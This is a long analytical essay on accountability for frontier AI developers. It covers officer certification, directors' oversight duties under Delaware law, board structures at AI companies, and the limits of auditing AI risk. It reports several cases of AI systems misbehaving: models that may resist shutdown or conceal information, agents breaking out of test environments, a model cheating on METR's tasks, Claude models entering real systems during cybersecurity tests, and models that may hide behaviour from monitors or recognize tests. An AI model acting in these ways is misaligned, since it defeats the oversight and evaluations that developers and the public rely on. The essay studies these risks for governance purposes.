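Reuters saw a draft of Anthropic's S-1 before publication. An opinion piece in Common Dreams cites Reuters' report that Anthropic warned investors that its models could "resist shutdown" and "conceal or manipulate information". In the public version, 93 of the 335 pages are about risk, compared with 38 of more than 250 in SpaceX's filing (Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*). In a passage that bears directly on certification, Anthropic tells investors that it regularly makes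 judgement calls about whether a model is safe enough to release, and that it cannot guarantee that its safeguards will be adequate (NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*).

A risk warning in a prospectus is close to the opposite of a safety certificate. A certificate can make its signatory liable if something goes wrong, while a risk warning can reduce liability, as The Jerusalem Post points out in a report on SpaceX's filing. The SEC does not vouch for what a prospectus says, and Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) carries the standard notice that no regulator has "passed upon the accuracy or adequacy of this prospectus".

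Under section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, investors who bought a company's shares can sue its directors, and the officers who signed the registration statement, if that statement (which includes the prospectus) was materially false or misleading. The directors and officers can defend themselves by showing that they made a reasonable investigation and had good grounds to believe the statement was true. The company cannot use this defence.

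Companies file the Sarbanes-Oxley certificates later, with their regular reports. Anthropic's prospectus included its results to the end of September, so the first certificates should accompany its annual report for 2026, due early in 2027. Other developers are further along. xAI announced in February 2026 that it would merge with SpaceX (Bloomberg Government's *Musk's xAI Merger Poses Bigger Threat to OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026)), and SpaceX listed in June. The chief executives of Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft have signed the certificates for years without vouching for a safety framework.

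Suppose Tern's developer is also listed, and its annual report tells investors that the company tests every model for biological dangers before release. The chief executive's section 302 certificate covers the whole report, not just the accounts, so it is false if she knows the claim is false and the claim would matter to a reasonable investor. The SEC has also applied its rules on disclosure procedures to matters outside finance. In 2023 the games company Activision Blizzard paid $35 million to settle charges that included having no proper procedure for passing staff complaints about misconduct to the people who wrote its reports.

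But if the same false claim appears only in Tern's system card, the certificate does not cover it, though ordinary securities fraud law might. In 2023, the SEC sued SolarWinds, a software company, and its chief information security officer after a major hack. A judge dismissed most of the case but let the SEC proceed over a security statement on the company's website, since investors could have relied on it. The SEC dropped what remained of the case in 2025.

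Sarbanes-Oxley is least useful for ensuring that safeguards are adequate. Officers can honestly sign an annual report that accurately describes weak safeguards. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, objects that the filing has little on the risks to everyone else, and argues that AI needs a second prospectus. He has a point, because securities law protects people who buy shares, and the victims of a pandemic may not own any.

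On the day of Anthropic's listing, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised that the company would take as long as necessary to be confident that its systems are safe. "We will not bend to either business or political pressure," he said, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. The promise is clearly his, but it does not specify who must be confident or on what evidence, so it would be very hard to show that he had broken it.

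### Does signing make people more honest?

Some supporters of certification hope that a signature affects the signer's conscience as well as their legal liability. For a time there seemed to be good evidence for a simple version of this. Shu and colleagues (2012) reported three experiments in which people who signed a promise of honesty at the top of a form were more truthful than people who signed at the bottom. In the largest, customers of an American car insurer reported their odometer readings. Lower readings could mean cheaper insurance, but customers who signed first reported driving about 10 percent more miles.

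In 2020 the same researchers and two colleagues published six new experiments in which signing first made no difference. One was a direct replication, with 1,235 people, of one of the original laboratory studies. The next year, the psychologists who run the blog Data Colada showed that somebody had almost certainly fabricated the insurance data, and the journal retracted the 2012 paper.

These experiments mainly compared signing at the top of a form with signing at the bottom, so the failed replication doesn't show that signatures are useless. The people signing were also reporting facts they already knew, whereas a chief executive mostly signs for work that other people did. The experiments didn't test whether people investigate before signing, which is what matters in her case.

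### A chief executive who signs a wrong report

Suppose the chief executive of Tern's developer signs this sentence: "The company complied with version 4 of its framework from 1 January to 30 June." In version 4, the company promises to cut off departing employees' access to model weights within a day. According to the security report she was given, this always happened. In fact, a software fault left 30 former employees with access for two months. An engineer noticed the fault, but his manager removed it from the report.

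The developer has broken its framework, and SB 53 would allow a fine for that. Whether the officer who signed should also pay a penalty depends on what she did before signing. In one version, she asked the internal audit team to check a sample of departures, which turned up no problems. In another, the engineer wrote to her in May and she never followed up. Rules modelled on those above would treat her as follows.

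| Rule | She checked and found nothing | She ignored the engineer |
|---|---|---|
| Perjury, as in the early SB 1047 | No offence | An offence only if she did not honestly believe the statement |
| Sarbanes-Oxley section 906 | No offence | An offence only if prosecutors prove that she knew |
| British duty of responsibility | No penalty if her checks were reasonable | Probably a fine or a ban |
| Repayment of bonuses | She repays | She repays |

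The last row adapts section 304 of Sarbanes-Oxley. If misconduct forces a company to correct its accounts, the chief executive and chief financial officer must repay their bonuses for the year after the false accounts appeared, even if the misconduct was someone else's. The SEC used the section against Maynard Jenkins, the former head of the car-parts retailer CSK Auto, without accusing him of any wrongdoing. In 2011 he agreed to return $2.8 million.

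Prison would be unjust for the chief executive who checked. Making her repay her bonus is easier to defend, because she received it for a year that went worse than the board believed. The prospect of repayment also gives her a reason to find out about faults even when nobody could prove that she knew of them. The British test gives the most sensible result for the chief executive who ignored the engineer, because she had a warning and a duty to act on it, even though she did not lie.

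None of these rules applies to the manager who altered the report unless he also had to sign something. Many listed companies therefore ask lower-level managers to certify their own parts before the chief executive signs for the whole.

### Scapegoats, paperwork and candour

#### Scapegoats

Those lower signatures can also move the blame downwards. In the SolarWinds case the SEC sued the head of security, and at TSB the individual fine went to the head of technology. At an AI developer the obvious person to blame is the safety lead, who wrote the memo that everyone else relied on. Good people would avoid that job if signing could ruin the safety lead but not the chief executive.

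Sarbanes-Oxley partly prevents top officers from passing responsibility down, because it requires the chief executive and chief financial officer to sign. They can collect signatures from subordinates, but must still sign themselves. For an AI framework, whoever can stop a release should sign. At Tern, that is the chief executive. The safety lead could sign a narrower statement that the test results are complete and accurate.

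#### Defensive paperwork

An officer who must show that she took reasonable steps will want proof of every step. Some of this paperwork is useful, such as the list of materials reviewed that SB 1047 would have required. But a team that spends three weeks documenting a test has less time to run a second one, and it may write the documents more for a future judge than for the engineers. This work is easier to justify for a few checkable promises than for every sentence in a framework. An officer could reasonably certify that the company completed each promised test, protected the weights as described and published every change on time.

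#### Loss of candour

The most serious objection to personal penalties in AI is that people may stop writing down their doubts. If Amodei faced prison for approving a mistaken "low" rating, his lawyers might advise him to cut the risk report's list of ways it could be wrong, and staff might raise their worries by phone instead of in writing. Holden Karnofsky thought that Anthropic's old promise to pause already created pressure to find that models lacked dangerous abilities. A personal penalty would add to that pressure if it depended on the same finding.

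The piece in Common Dreams proposes making company leaders pay out of their own pockets if they carelessly vouch for a model's safety or overrule their own safety staff. Neither the company nor an insurer could pay for them. British regulators already forbid banks to pay their managers' fines, so that part is workable. Punishing people who override findings in bad faith is also reasonable. But "safe" is a poor term for officers to certify, because nobody yet knows how to measure the safety of a frontier model, and a court would have to decide years later how much care was due in 2026.

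A certificate of compliance discourages candour much less. An officer can truthfully certify that the team finished the promised biology trial even when the system card describes the result as unclear. New York's acknowledgement form protects candour further, because an officer who finds a broken promise can truthfully sign that form instead. This works only if the consequences for her are much lighter when she admits a breach than when she hides it.

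## What directors must oversee, and how AI companies' boards do it

The chief executive who signs for Tern's safety answers to the board, which can question, overrule or dismiss her. Tern's directors received a thick file after she had approved the release. The company's framework didn't require them to act on it, though company law may have. OpenAI, Anthropic and Alphabet, Google's parent, are Delaware companies, and Delaware's courts hold that directors must make a good-faith effort to monitor a company's central legal and safety risks, which lawyers call the duty of oversight.

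### How the courts built the duty

#### Caremark: directors need a reporting system

Caremark was a health-care company with about 7,000 employees and ninety branches. It paid doctors for research and advice, and some of those doctors referred patients to it. Federal law bans paying for referrals of patients who are on public health programmes. Caremark pleaded guilty to mail fraud and paid about $250 million in all, and its shareholders sued the directors to recover the money for the company.

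Until 1996, directors relied on a 1963 ruling that they need not set up a "corporate system of espionage" unless they had a reason for suspicion. Allen (1996), the judge in *In re Caremark International Inc. Derivative Litigation*, read that ruling narrowly. He held that directors must try in good faith to ensure that the company has a system for bringing them timely and accurate information, including on whether the company is obeying the law. They can decide how detailed the system should be.

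Caremark's board had an ethics committee and an internal audit plan, and lawyers had advised that the contracts were lawful. Allen approved a settlement in which the company promised reforms, such as a new compliance committee, and the directors paid nothing. He called the shareholders' theory possibly the hardest in company law to win on.

#### Stone v. Ritter: directors must know that they are failing

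The bank AmSouth paid $50 million in fines and penalties because its staff had failed to report suspicious transactions, including some by two men running a Ponzi scheme. Its shareholders sued the directors and lost. Writing for Delaware's Supreme Court in *Stone v. Ritter*, Holland (2006) set out two ways directors can breach their duty of oversight. They can completely fail to set up any reporting system or controls, or set one up and then consciously fail to monitor it. Either way, the shareholders must show that the directors knew they were not doing their job.

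Holland classed this conscious neglect as disloyalty, and a Delaware company's charter cannot exempt its directors from paying damages for disloyalty or bad faith. It can exempt them from paying damages for carelessness, and most charters do, so a director who tries to oversee a company and does it badly will rarely pay anything.

AmSouth's directors had tried to oversee compliance. The bank had a compliance department of nineteen people, whose head presented to the board every year, and a board committee reviewed the programme every quarter. The system failed, but the court refused to treat that failure as proof that the directors had acted in bad faith.

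#### Marchand v. Barnhill: the managers' compliance is not the board's oversight

Blue Bell, a Texas ice cream maker, had ten positive tests for the bacterium listeria in 2014. Its managers knew about them, but the board's minutes for that year do not mention listeria. They record that an outside sanitation audit "went well". The following year an outbreak killed three people.

The directors argued that Blue Bell had safety manuals, commissioned audits and received regular visits from government inspectors. Writing for the Supreme Court in *Marchand v. Barnhill*, Strine (2019) replied that these facts showed only what the managers were doing. The board had no committee for food safety, no schedule for discussing it and no rule requiring managers to report problems. Food safety was "mission critical" for a company that made little except ice cream, so the court allowed the suit to proceed.

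Like Blue Bell's manuals, a safety framework and a system card may be excellent, but they describe the work of the developer's staff. To show that they had overseen that work, Tern's directors would need their own regular source of information about it, including bad news.

#### Boeing: ignoring the first disaster

Two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people. In 2021 Delaware's Court of Chancery allowed a shareholder suit against Boeing's directors to go ahead on both grounds in *Stone v. Ritter*. According to the complaint, no board committee was responsible for aircraft safety before the first crash, and afterwards the directors treated that crash mainly as a public-relations problem. JD Supra, a legal publisher, reports that the suit also accused the board of focusing on rapid production. The directors settled for $237.5 million, which their insurers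 paid to the company.

#### McDonald's: officers have the duty too

*In re McDonald's Corporation Stockholder Derivative Litigation* (Laster, 2023) held that officers, like directors, have a duty of oversight. Shareholders alleged that David Fairhurst, who was the head of human resources at McDonald's, had harassed staff and that his department had ignored complaints of sexual harassment. Fairhurst argued that only directors had a duty of oversight. Under the ruling, officers must make a good-faith effort to gather the information needed for their own areas, and must deal with warning signs there or report them upwards. A chief executive's area is the whole company. Officers, like directors, are liable for oversight failures only if they acted in bad faith.

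About five weeks later, the same judge dismissed the claims against the directors because they had responded to the warnings, for example with new training and policies. That also ended the case against Fairhurst, since the board could decide fairly whether the company should sue him. At Tern's developer, this ruling matters most for the safety lead. If she learns that her team abandoned a promised biology trial, she cannot simply keep this from the chief executive and the board.

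### Why most claims fail

An oversight claim belongs to the company, so shareholders bring it on the company's behalf and any damages go to the company. The families of people killed by a pathogen made with Tern's help could not bring one unless they owned shares, and even then any damages would go to Tern.

Because the claim belongs to the company, shareholders normally have to ask the board to sue. They can skip this step only if at least half of the directors could not judge the request fairly, perhaps because they would probably be liable themselves. In the Blue Bell case, the lower court counted seven such directors, one short of the eight the shareholder needed. The Supreme Court counted an eighth, who owed his career to the chief executive's family.

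The complaint must also contain specific facts about what happened in the boardroom, which shareholders need before they can use the lawsuit to demand evidence. To find these facts, they can ask to inspect the company's records. The law firm Weil Gotshal (2021) concluded from the Boeing ruling that directors should document their oversight in a form the company can hand over. That advice has become more important since 2025, when Delaware limited the right of inspection mainly to formal documents such as minutes and board papers. If the minutes omit a subject, a court may infer that the directors never discussed it.

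Most oversight claims fail because the company had a system for reporting risks to the board. General Motors took years to recall cars with faulty ignition switches that killed many people, but a court dismissed the shareholders' suit against its directors in 2015 because the company had such a system. The shareholders' real complaint was that it should have had a better one.

Plaintiffs' odds may have improved a little. *Conceptualizing Caremark* (2025), by a law professor at Reichman University, finds that a series of 2023 rulings took a "liberal" approach that makes it easier to hold individual decision-makers to account. But a developer's board that has a safety committee, receives regular reports and sometimes responds to them is still very unlikely to lose such a case.

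### Taking a risk and breaking the law

Delaware gives directors wide freedom to take business risks. Under the business judgment rule, a court will not hold them liable for a decision that loses money if they reached it in good faith and by a rational process. Allen wrote that the rule protects even a decision a judge later considers "stupid". After Citigroup lost billions of dollars on subprime mortgages, its shareholders sued the directors for failing to see the danger, and the court dismissed the claim in 2009.

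Suppose Tern's directors study the unclear biology results, question the safety lead and agree to the release. If the model then helps someone start an epidemic, the directors would have a strong defence, because they considered the risk and accepted it.

Directors have no such freedom to break the law, even when doing so is profitable. In *Stone v. Ritter*, the court listed acting with intent to violate the law as an example of bad faith. If releasing Tern a month early would be illegal but would earn $300 million and incur a fine of only $1 million, the directors still may not approve it. Shareholders could still find it difficult to recover anything if they did, since the company would have gained $299 million. *Conceptualizing Caremark* treats the calculation of damages as a policy question when a company has profited from skirting regulations.

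#### When the law is the company's own framework

Since 2026, California's SB 53 has required large developers to follow their published safety frameworks. A board that knowingly approves a release in breach of its company's framework is therefore choosing to violate state law, which would be much harder to defend as a business judgement. Before 2026, approving such a release was a business decision to depart from company policy, though it might also have misled customers or investors.

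If Birch's directors learn that the filters stop 98 percent of dangerous requests instead of the promised 99, and vote to release the model anyway, they have knowingly broken the law. Alder's directors can approve much weaker filters without that risk, so directors have the same reason as their companies to prefer vague frameworks.

No court appears to have ruled on the point, and directors would have several ways to avoid liability. They could have the company change the framework before the release, which is legal. They could rely on advice that an ambiguous promise did not apply, as OpenAI argued in the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex. Experts had likewise told Caremark's directors that the company's contracts were lawful but open to challenge, and Allen saw no evidence that the directors were unreasonable to believe them. SB 53 also does not cover a promise that appears only in a voluntary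 document.

The statute may matter more for what directors have to monitor. Strine asked whether the board had a system for the company's "central compliance risks". Anthropic and OpenAI sell little except AI, and several states now regulate its most serious dangers, so their directors would have difficulty arguing that catastrophic risk is not central. Alphabet's directors could try to argue this, since the company still earns most of its money from advertising.

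### What public benefit status changes

Anthropic and OpenAI's operating company are both public benefit corporations, which are for-profit companies whose charters name a public benefit. Delaware law requires their directors to balance the shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company's conduct materially affects, and the stated benefit.

Suppose delaying Tern for six months would cost $2 billion. The directors of an ordinary company could defend the delay by arguing that a disaster would cost shareholders even more. The directors of a public benefit corporation could also defend it by arguing that it protects the public, even if shareholders never get the money back.

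But the status doesn't oblige them to delay. A decision about the balance is lawful if the directors are informed and have no personal interest in it, and a person of sound judgement could have approved it. Many decisions to release would also meet that standard. Only shareholders, not members of the public, can sue to enforce the balance, and they need to own at least 2 percent of the shares or, in a listed company, $2 million worth if that is less.

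A company can also give the status up. xAI began as a benefit corporation in Nevada and had dropped the status by May 2024.

### Five boards compared

All five boards below can use their general legal authority to order their chief executive not to release a model. They differ in who could remove the directors for giving that order and in how much the directors would know when they gave it.

| Company | Who chooses the directors | What they see of model safety | Specific power to stop a release |
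|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | The charity that controls the company | A committee of the charity's board reviews safety and security | Yes, held by the committee |
| Anthropic | A trust chooses some and other shareholders the rest | Every Risk Report, with the decision and internal criticism | Only if the case relies heavily on marginal risk |
| Alphabet | Shareholders; the two founders have about half the votes | What executives bring to the audit and compliance committee | None published |
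| Meta | Shareholders; Mark Zuckerberg has most of the votes | What executives bring to the board and its audit and risk committee | None published |
| SpaceX, owner of xAI | Shareholders; Elon Musk has most of the votes | Little is public | None published |

#### OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

OpenAI's committee has the strongest formal power because two public officials insisted on it. The attorneys general of Delaware and California supervise charities, and they could have challenged OpenAI's plan to turn its business into a public benefit corporation. In October 2025 they agreed not to, on conditions that included the following:

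- On questions of safety and security, the company's directors may consider only OpenAI's mission and must disregard the shareholders' profits.
- The committee can require safeguards or halt a release, even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow the model out.
- The committee's chair, then the computer scientist Zico Kolter, sits on the charity's board but not on the company's. He may attend the company's board meetings and receive its information on safety.
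- Within a year, the charity must have at least two directors, including the chair, who do not also sit on the company's board.

The second condition lets the committee judge whether the framework is adequate, as well as whether the company complied with it. If OpenAI had a framework like Alder's, the committee could accept that the company had fully complied and still block the release.

The last condition addresses the overlap between the two boards. When the attorneys general agreed to the plan, Kolter was the only director of the charity who did not also sit on the company's board. A charity can hardly supervise a company if the same people run both, and two directors who sit only on the charity's board are still a small minority.

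OpenAI paused parts of its training in August and September 2026 after its agents broke out of test environments, and it reportedly shelved a release planned for October. It announced the training pauses as company decisions. There is little public evidence of whether the committee ordered them, recommended them or heard about them afterwards, so nobody outside the company can tell whether the committee's power has ever changed the outcome.

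#### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust owns a special class of shares that lets it elect some of the company's directors. Its trustees have no financial stake in the company, and they choose their own successors. Under the plan Anthropic described in 2023, the trust would start with one of five board seats and be able to elect a majority within four years. The trust appointed its first director in May 2024.

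The trustees' power over who sits on the board is a slow way to influence a release. If they disagreed with the chief executive about a model due out next week, they could ask the directors to intervene and could appoint different directors later. They can also request an external review, but it may come too late.

A large enough majority of Anthropic's shareholders can also change the trust's terms without the trustees' consent. Anthropic included this provision in case the arrangement turned out badly, which is sensible for an untested design, but it makes the trust weakest when nearly all the investors want the same thing.

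In August 2026 Anthropic said it had paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks and halted outside cybersecurity tests. As with OpenAI, it is unclear what the board or the trust contributed to these decisions.

#### Alphabet, Meta and SpaceX

At these three companies, some of the people the board is supposed to supervise choose its members or are close to those who do. Zuckerberg is Meta's chairman, chief executive and controlling shareholder. He said in September 2026 that Meta had delayed its Muse model over safety and security concerns. A controlling founder can evidently stop a launch without persuading anyone, but if Zuckerberg had wanted to go ahead, a director who objected could have lost her seat at the next election.

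Google DeepMind's framework assigns the review of dangerous capabilities to councils of the company's own staff. In 2024, Alphabet's shareholders rejected a proposal to add AI to the written duties of the board's audit and compliance committee. The directors can still ask about AI, but a shareholder would find it harder to show that they had neglected an assigned duty than if the proposal had passed.

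SpaceX is a Texas company, and the Delaware cases do not bind Texas courts. A 2025 Texas law lets a listed company set a minimum shareholding, of up to 3 percent of its shares, for shareholders who want to sue directors on its behalf. At a company worth $1 trillion, a 3 percent minimum would be $30 billion of shares.

### Formal and practical power: OpenAI in November 2023

The best-known attempt by an AI company's board to use its power took place at OpenAI, where a charity's directors controlled the company. On 17 November 2023, four of the six directors dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with them. Nobody seriously disputed their right to do so.

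The directors could not make Altman's dismissal last. Microsoft, the largest investor, offered to hire him and anyone who followed him. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave. Many had been about to sell shares in a deal that valued the company at around $86 billion, and the dismissal put that deal in doubt. Within five days Altman was set to return, and three of the four directors who had voted against him left the board.

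After OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive, the company's new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to review the events. The firm found that the old board had acted within its discretion, but that concerns about product safety had not caused the dismissal. The episode is therefore limited evidence of what happens when a board makes a safety decision. Still, a board that tried to stop a valuable model would face some of the same pressure from employees and investors who stood to lose money.

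The old directors also had poor information. Helen Toner, one of the four, later said the board had learned about ChatGPT's release from Twitter. The directors explained their decision so briefly that employees had little reason to take their side.

The committee's power to halt a release should be easier to use than the power to dismiss a popular chief executive. If Tern's directors delay the launch for two weeks so the team can finish a biology trial, few engineers will resign over it. But the directors have to hear about the unfinished trial before the launch and be able to tell the staff why it matters.

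### Internal audit and the White House accord

Directors who meet a few times a year cannot check test logs themselves. Large companies in other industries often organize risk oversight using the three-lines model, which the Institute of Internal Auditors promotes. The first line is the staff who run the business and manage its risks. The second is specialists, such as a compliance department, who advise and challenge those staff. The third is internal audit, which examines the first two and reports to the board, so that no manager can remove a finding before the board sees it.

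At Tern's developer, the engineers who build the filters are in the first line and the safety lead is in the second. An internal auditor would pick some promises from the framework and look for proof that the company had kept them. For example, she could compare a list of former employees with the access records for the model's weights, which would reveal the 30 people who still had access two months after leaving. She would not need to be an expert in biology or machine learning for this check.

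Few safety frameworks mention such a person. Stelling and colleagues gave seven of the twelve companies zero for involving internal audit, and the median score for having a dedicated executive risk officer was also zero. They often could not tell who made the final decision or who could veto it. A company that scored zero may well have internal auditors for its accounts, but its framework gives them no role in AI safety.

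#### The accord's four layers

The accord that six companies signed in September 2026 would bring them closer to the three-lines model. Infosecurity Magazine notes that the board committee is to hear from the teams running the controls and from the internal and outside auditors. On 3 December the companies met members of the administration's AI task force and agreed on dates, according to a White House statement reported by CNA.

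| Layer of the accord | Closest part of the three-lines model | Date agreed on 3 December |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls on what models can do and whether they behave as intended | First line, with help from the second | Announce a process by 31 December 2026; have minimum standards in place by 31 January 2027 |
| Internal team that checks whether the controls work | Second or third line, depending on whom the team reports to | Form it by 31 December 2026 |
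| Outside auditor or evaluator | Outside the three lines | Hire one by 31 December 2026 |
| Independent board committee | The board | "Aim" to meet by 31 January 2027 to review compliance |

The internal team could turn out to be weak. If it reports to the head of research, that person can ignore its findings. It becomes internal audit only if the board committee appoints its leader, sets its budget and reads its findings before executives edit them. Under the accord, the committee receives the team's reports, which is a good start, but the published terms do not settle who appoints the leader, who sets the budget or whether executives can edit the findings first.

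The timetable is also odd. The companies are to hire auditors a month before the minimum standards for their controls are due, so the auditors may start without a standard to test against. The committees are to hold their first meetings by the day the standards are due, but they can hardly review how well a control works when it has only just come into force. A more realistic task for the first meeting would be to decide what the committee wants to see and how often.

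The National Law Review points out that the accord does not specify what a committee must do when an auditor finds a serious problem. The duty of oversight partly fills this gap for the Delaware companies. Once an auditor has told the committee in writing that a model's controls do not work, its members can no longer claim that they didn't know. If they did nothing, shareholders would have the kind of evidence that most oversight claims lack. A voluntary accord with no penalties could therefore increase the directors' legal exposure. It could also tempt a company to ask its auditors for milder wording.

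### A board that receives everything and asks nothing

Suppose Tern's directors meet every quarter. Before each meeting they receive a 300-page risk report, the executives' decision and staff criticisms. For two years the minutes contain the same sentence, "The board received the report," and no director asks a question.

Then the company releases a new version of Tern, somebody uses it to make a pathogen, and the company faces billions of dollars in claims. If none of the reports had mentioned a problem, a shareholder suit would almost certainly fail, because the directors had a reporting system and, like AmSouth's directors, relied on it. Their silence looks bad, but a court would struggle to find that they knew they were neglecting their duty.

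If page 212 of the latest report stated that the team had stopped the biology trial halfway, contrary to the framework, the directors could say that they never noticed. That may be their best defence, since overlooking one page out of 300 is closer to carelessness than to bad faith. The shareholders would reply that directors who ask no questions at eight meetings in a row have consciously given up monitoring. Judges usually give boards the benefit of the doubt, so the shareholders would probably lose if page 212 were their only evidence.

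They would have a much stronger case if the safety lead had put the abandoned trial in the first line of her covering letter. The directors would then have received a plain warning that the company was about to break the law, and the minutes would show no response. Boeing's shareholders alleged something similar about the months after the first crash.

Under the law, a company thus benefits, up to a point, from burying bad news in a long report. A board can remove that benefit by asking for a one-page list of every promise in the framework that the company has broken since the last meeting. It can also ask for this list before a release, and meet the safety lead and the head of internal audit without the chief executive in the room. An officer who gave a false answer would have deceived the board about her own area of responsibility, and the McDonald's ruling would make it much easier to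 hold her to account.

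## Why some AI risks are hard to audit

A company can break a promise without anyone noticing, and for some promises nobody yet knows how to check whether they have been kept. If Tern's board asks for its one-page list of broken promises, the safety lead could therefore be wrong to reply that there are none, even if she has read every report, spoken to every team and believes what she says.

A claim is auditable if a competent outsider, with reasonable access to the company's people, records and models, could find out whether it is true. This depends on the claim as well as the company, so even a very open developer can make claims that nobody can check.

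Four obstacles can stop the outsider, and three of them also stop the developer.

| Obstacle | A claim about Tern that runs into it | Would access or money remove the obstacle? | Does it also defeat the developer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing access | The team completed the biology trial | Yes, if the developer opens its records | No |
| Missing standards | Tern cannot do AI research on its own | Partly, but experts must also agree on a method | Yes, though the developer may have more evidence |
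| Rare events | Tern breaks into an outside system in fewer than one task in a million | Partly, at a cost that grows as the event gets rarer | Yes |
| Behaviour that differs between tests and use | Tern behaves as well with customers as it did in tests | Not with present methods | Yes |

If a risk is hard to audit only because outsiders lack access, the developer knows the answer and outsiders have to decide whether to believe the developer. If it is hard to audit for other reasons, even an honest developer may not know the answer.

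### Missing access

METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June with more access than most outsiders get. OpenAI provided the final model, a "railfree" version, the raw text of the model's reasoning, and answers to a questionnaire about risk. This access let METR watch what the model did on METR's own tasks.

METR could not determine whether continued training might teach later models to hide bad behaviour from OpenAI's monitoring, a possibility that worried it. METR considers this impossible to check in an ordinary test before release, because the examiner would need deep access to the company's internal systems. OpenAI told METR about some incidents from its internal use of the model, but an outsider who sees only the incidents a company has found and shared cannot tell how many it missed.

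OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion that relied on non-public information. METR reports that it did not change its conclusions because of OpenAI's review, but it warns readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

Developers have reason to limit access, since a leak of trade secrets or model weights could do great harm. Illinois has partly addressed this by letting developers require auditors to read unredacted documents on the company's premises. This takes some staff time and is inconvenient for the developer, but it requires no scientific advance.

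### Missing standards

*Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) examines each provision of OpenAI's June 2026 proposal for a federal law. It points out that there is no accepted way to measure two of the dangers the proposal focuses on, loss of control and recursive self-improvement (AI speeding up the development of better AI). Even for cyberattacks and biological weapons, experts have not agreed on how to evaluate a model. There are no common audit standards, and hardly anyone is qualified to do the audits.

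Definitions could take years to settle. Congress passed a law in 2022 on reporting cyber incidents, and four years later the definition of a reportable incident was still unsettled. Khan also notices a gap in OpenAI's proposed yearly audit. The auditor would check whether the company followed its framework, but not whether its public report was complete or its redactions were justified.

METR's results for GPT-5.6 Sol show how much can depend on the lack of a rule for counting attempts in which a model cheats. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do the tasks that the model completes half the time. On METR's software tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same setup. It exploited faults in the test environment or used strategies that the task ruled out, so METR had to decide how to count those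 attempts.

METR normally counts cheating as failure, which gave GPT-5.6 a time horizon of about 11 hours. Counting it as success gave more than 270 hours, or nearly seven working weeks. Leaving those attempts out gave 71 hours, with a 95 percent range from 13 hours to 11,400, or more than five working years. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* compares the discrepancy to a bathroom scale that reads 130 pounds when you are barefoot and over 3,000 in boots. METR does not consider any of the three figures robust.

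There are reasonable arguments for more than one way of scoring a model that cheats on a test. If the question is whether the model can replace a programmer, it seems right to count cheating as failure, because the model has not done the task. But finding a hole in a test takes skill, and an examiner worried about dangerous abilities would not want to score that skill as zero. If a framework set a threshold of 100 hours without saying how to score cheating, the developer could honestly certify that the model was far below the threshold or far above it.

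METR still concluded that the model was not far beyond the best existing ones and could not fully automate AI research. It based this on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had supplied. The conclusion is reasonable, but less independent than one based on METR's own measurement would have been.

Running the same tasks again would not have helped much. Examiners need longer tasks with fewer loopholes, and they have to agree in advance on how to score cheating. More access does not solve this problem, since OpenAI itself admitted that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy in GPT-5.3-Codex.

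### Rare events

Even a good test with agreed scoring can miss a rare failure. Suppose a developer gives its AI system, Tern, 3,000 tasks to carry out on a computer, and Tern never breaks into an outside system. Tern might still do so at a rate too low to show up in 3,000 tasks.

Call the chance of a break-in on each task *p* and the number of tasks *n*. If the tasks are independent, the chance of seeing no break-ins at all is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The usual approach is to find the value of *p* at which a clean record would be a 5 percent fluke:

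(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

When *p* is small, the left side is very close to e^(−*pn*). Taking logarithms gives *pn* ≈ 3, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*.

After 3,000 clean runs, the 95 percent upper bound on the failure rate is 3/3,000, so the developer can claim only that the rate is below 1 in 1,000. If customers give Tern a million tasks a day, a rate just under that bound would mean almost a thousand break-ins a day.

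To support a claim of "below one in a million", the developer would need 3 million clean runs. At $2 each, they would cost $6 million, which a large developer can afford. But someone would also have to examine the results well enough to know that the runs were clean.

Aircraft makers face a harder version of this problem. Regulators expect an airliner's systems to fail catastrophically no more than about once in a billion flight hours, and one aircraft would have to fly for about 340,000 years without such a failure to demonstrate that. Manufacturers instead rely on parts with known failure rates, backup systems and strict control of the design. AI developers can add backups too, but nobody knows how to divide a language model into parts with known failure rates.

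#### Six runs in 141,006

In July 2026, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 cybersecurity test runs in which a Claude model could have reached the internet. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that six of those runs, about one in 23,500, were part of incidents in which a model got into a real organization's systems.

An auditor who picked 3,000 of those runs at random would have had an 88 percent chance of picking none of the six. To have a 95 percent chance of picking at least one, she would have needed about 55,000. Software can read that many transcripts, but the audit would then depend on how well the software recognizes an incident.

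#### Why the formula is usually too generous

The formula assumes that the trials are independent, but four of Anthropic's six runs used the same test scenario, so they mostly repeated any flaws in it. In that scenario, a fictional company happened to share its name with a real website.

Suppose Tern's 3,000 runs consist of 30 scenarios, each run 100 times, and Tern always behaves the same way within a scenario. The developer then has only 30 independent trials, and the upper bound rises from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 10. Real runs of the same scenario vary somewhat, so the true bound lies between those figures, but it is hard to say where.

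The formula also works only if the tests resemble real use. Customers will ask Tern to do things no tester thought of. Attackers are a bigger problem, because they choose their requests to make the filters fail. A filter that misses one dangerous request in 10,000 looks excellent in a random test, but an attacker can keep trying until one gets through and then share it with others. Developers therefore pay testers to attack their filters, though the result depends on the testers' skill and time as well as the strength of the filters.

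### Models that recognize a test

In 2015 Volkswagen admitted that its diesel cars contained software that detected an official emissions test and reduced pollution during it. Repeating the test would not have exposed this. Researchers at West Virginia University had found the discrepancy between test and road emissions by measuring exhaust while the cars were being driven.

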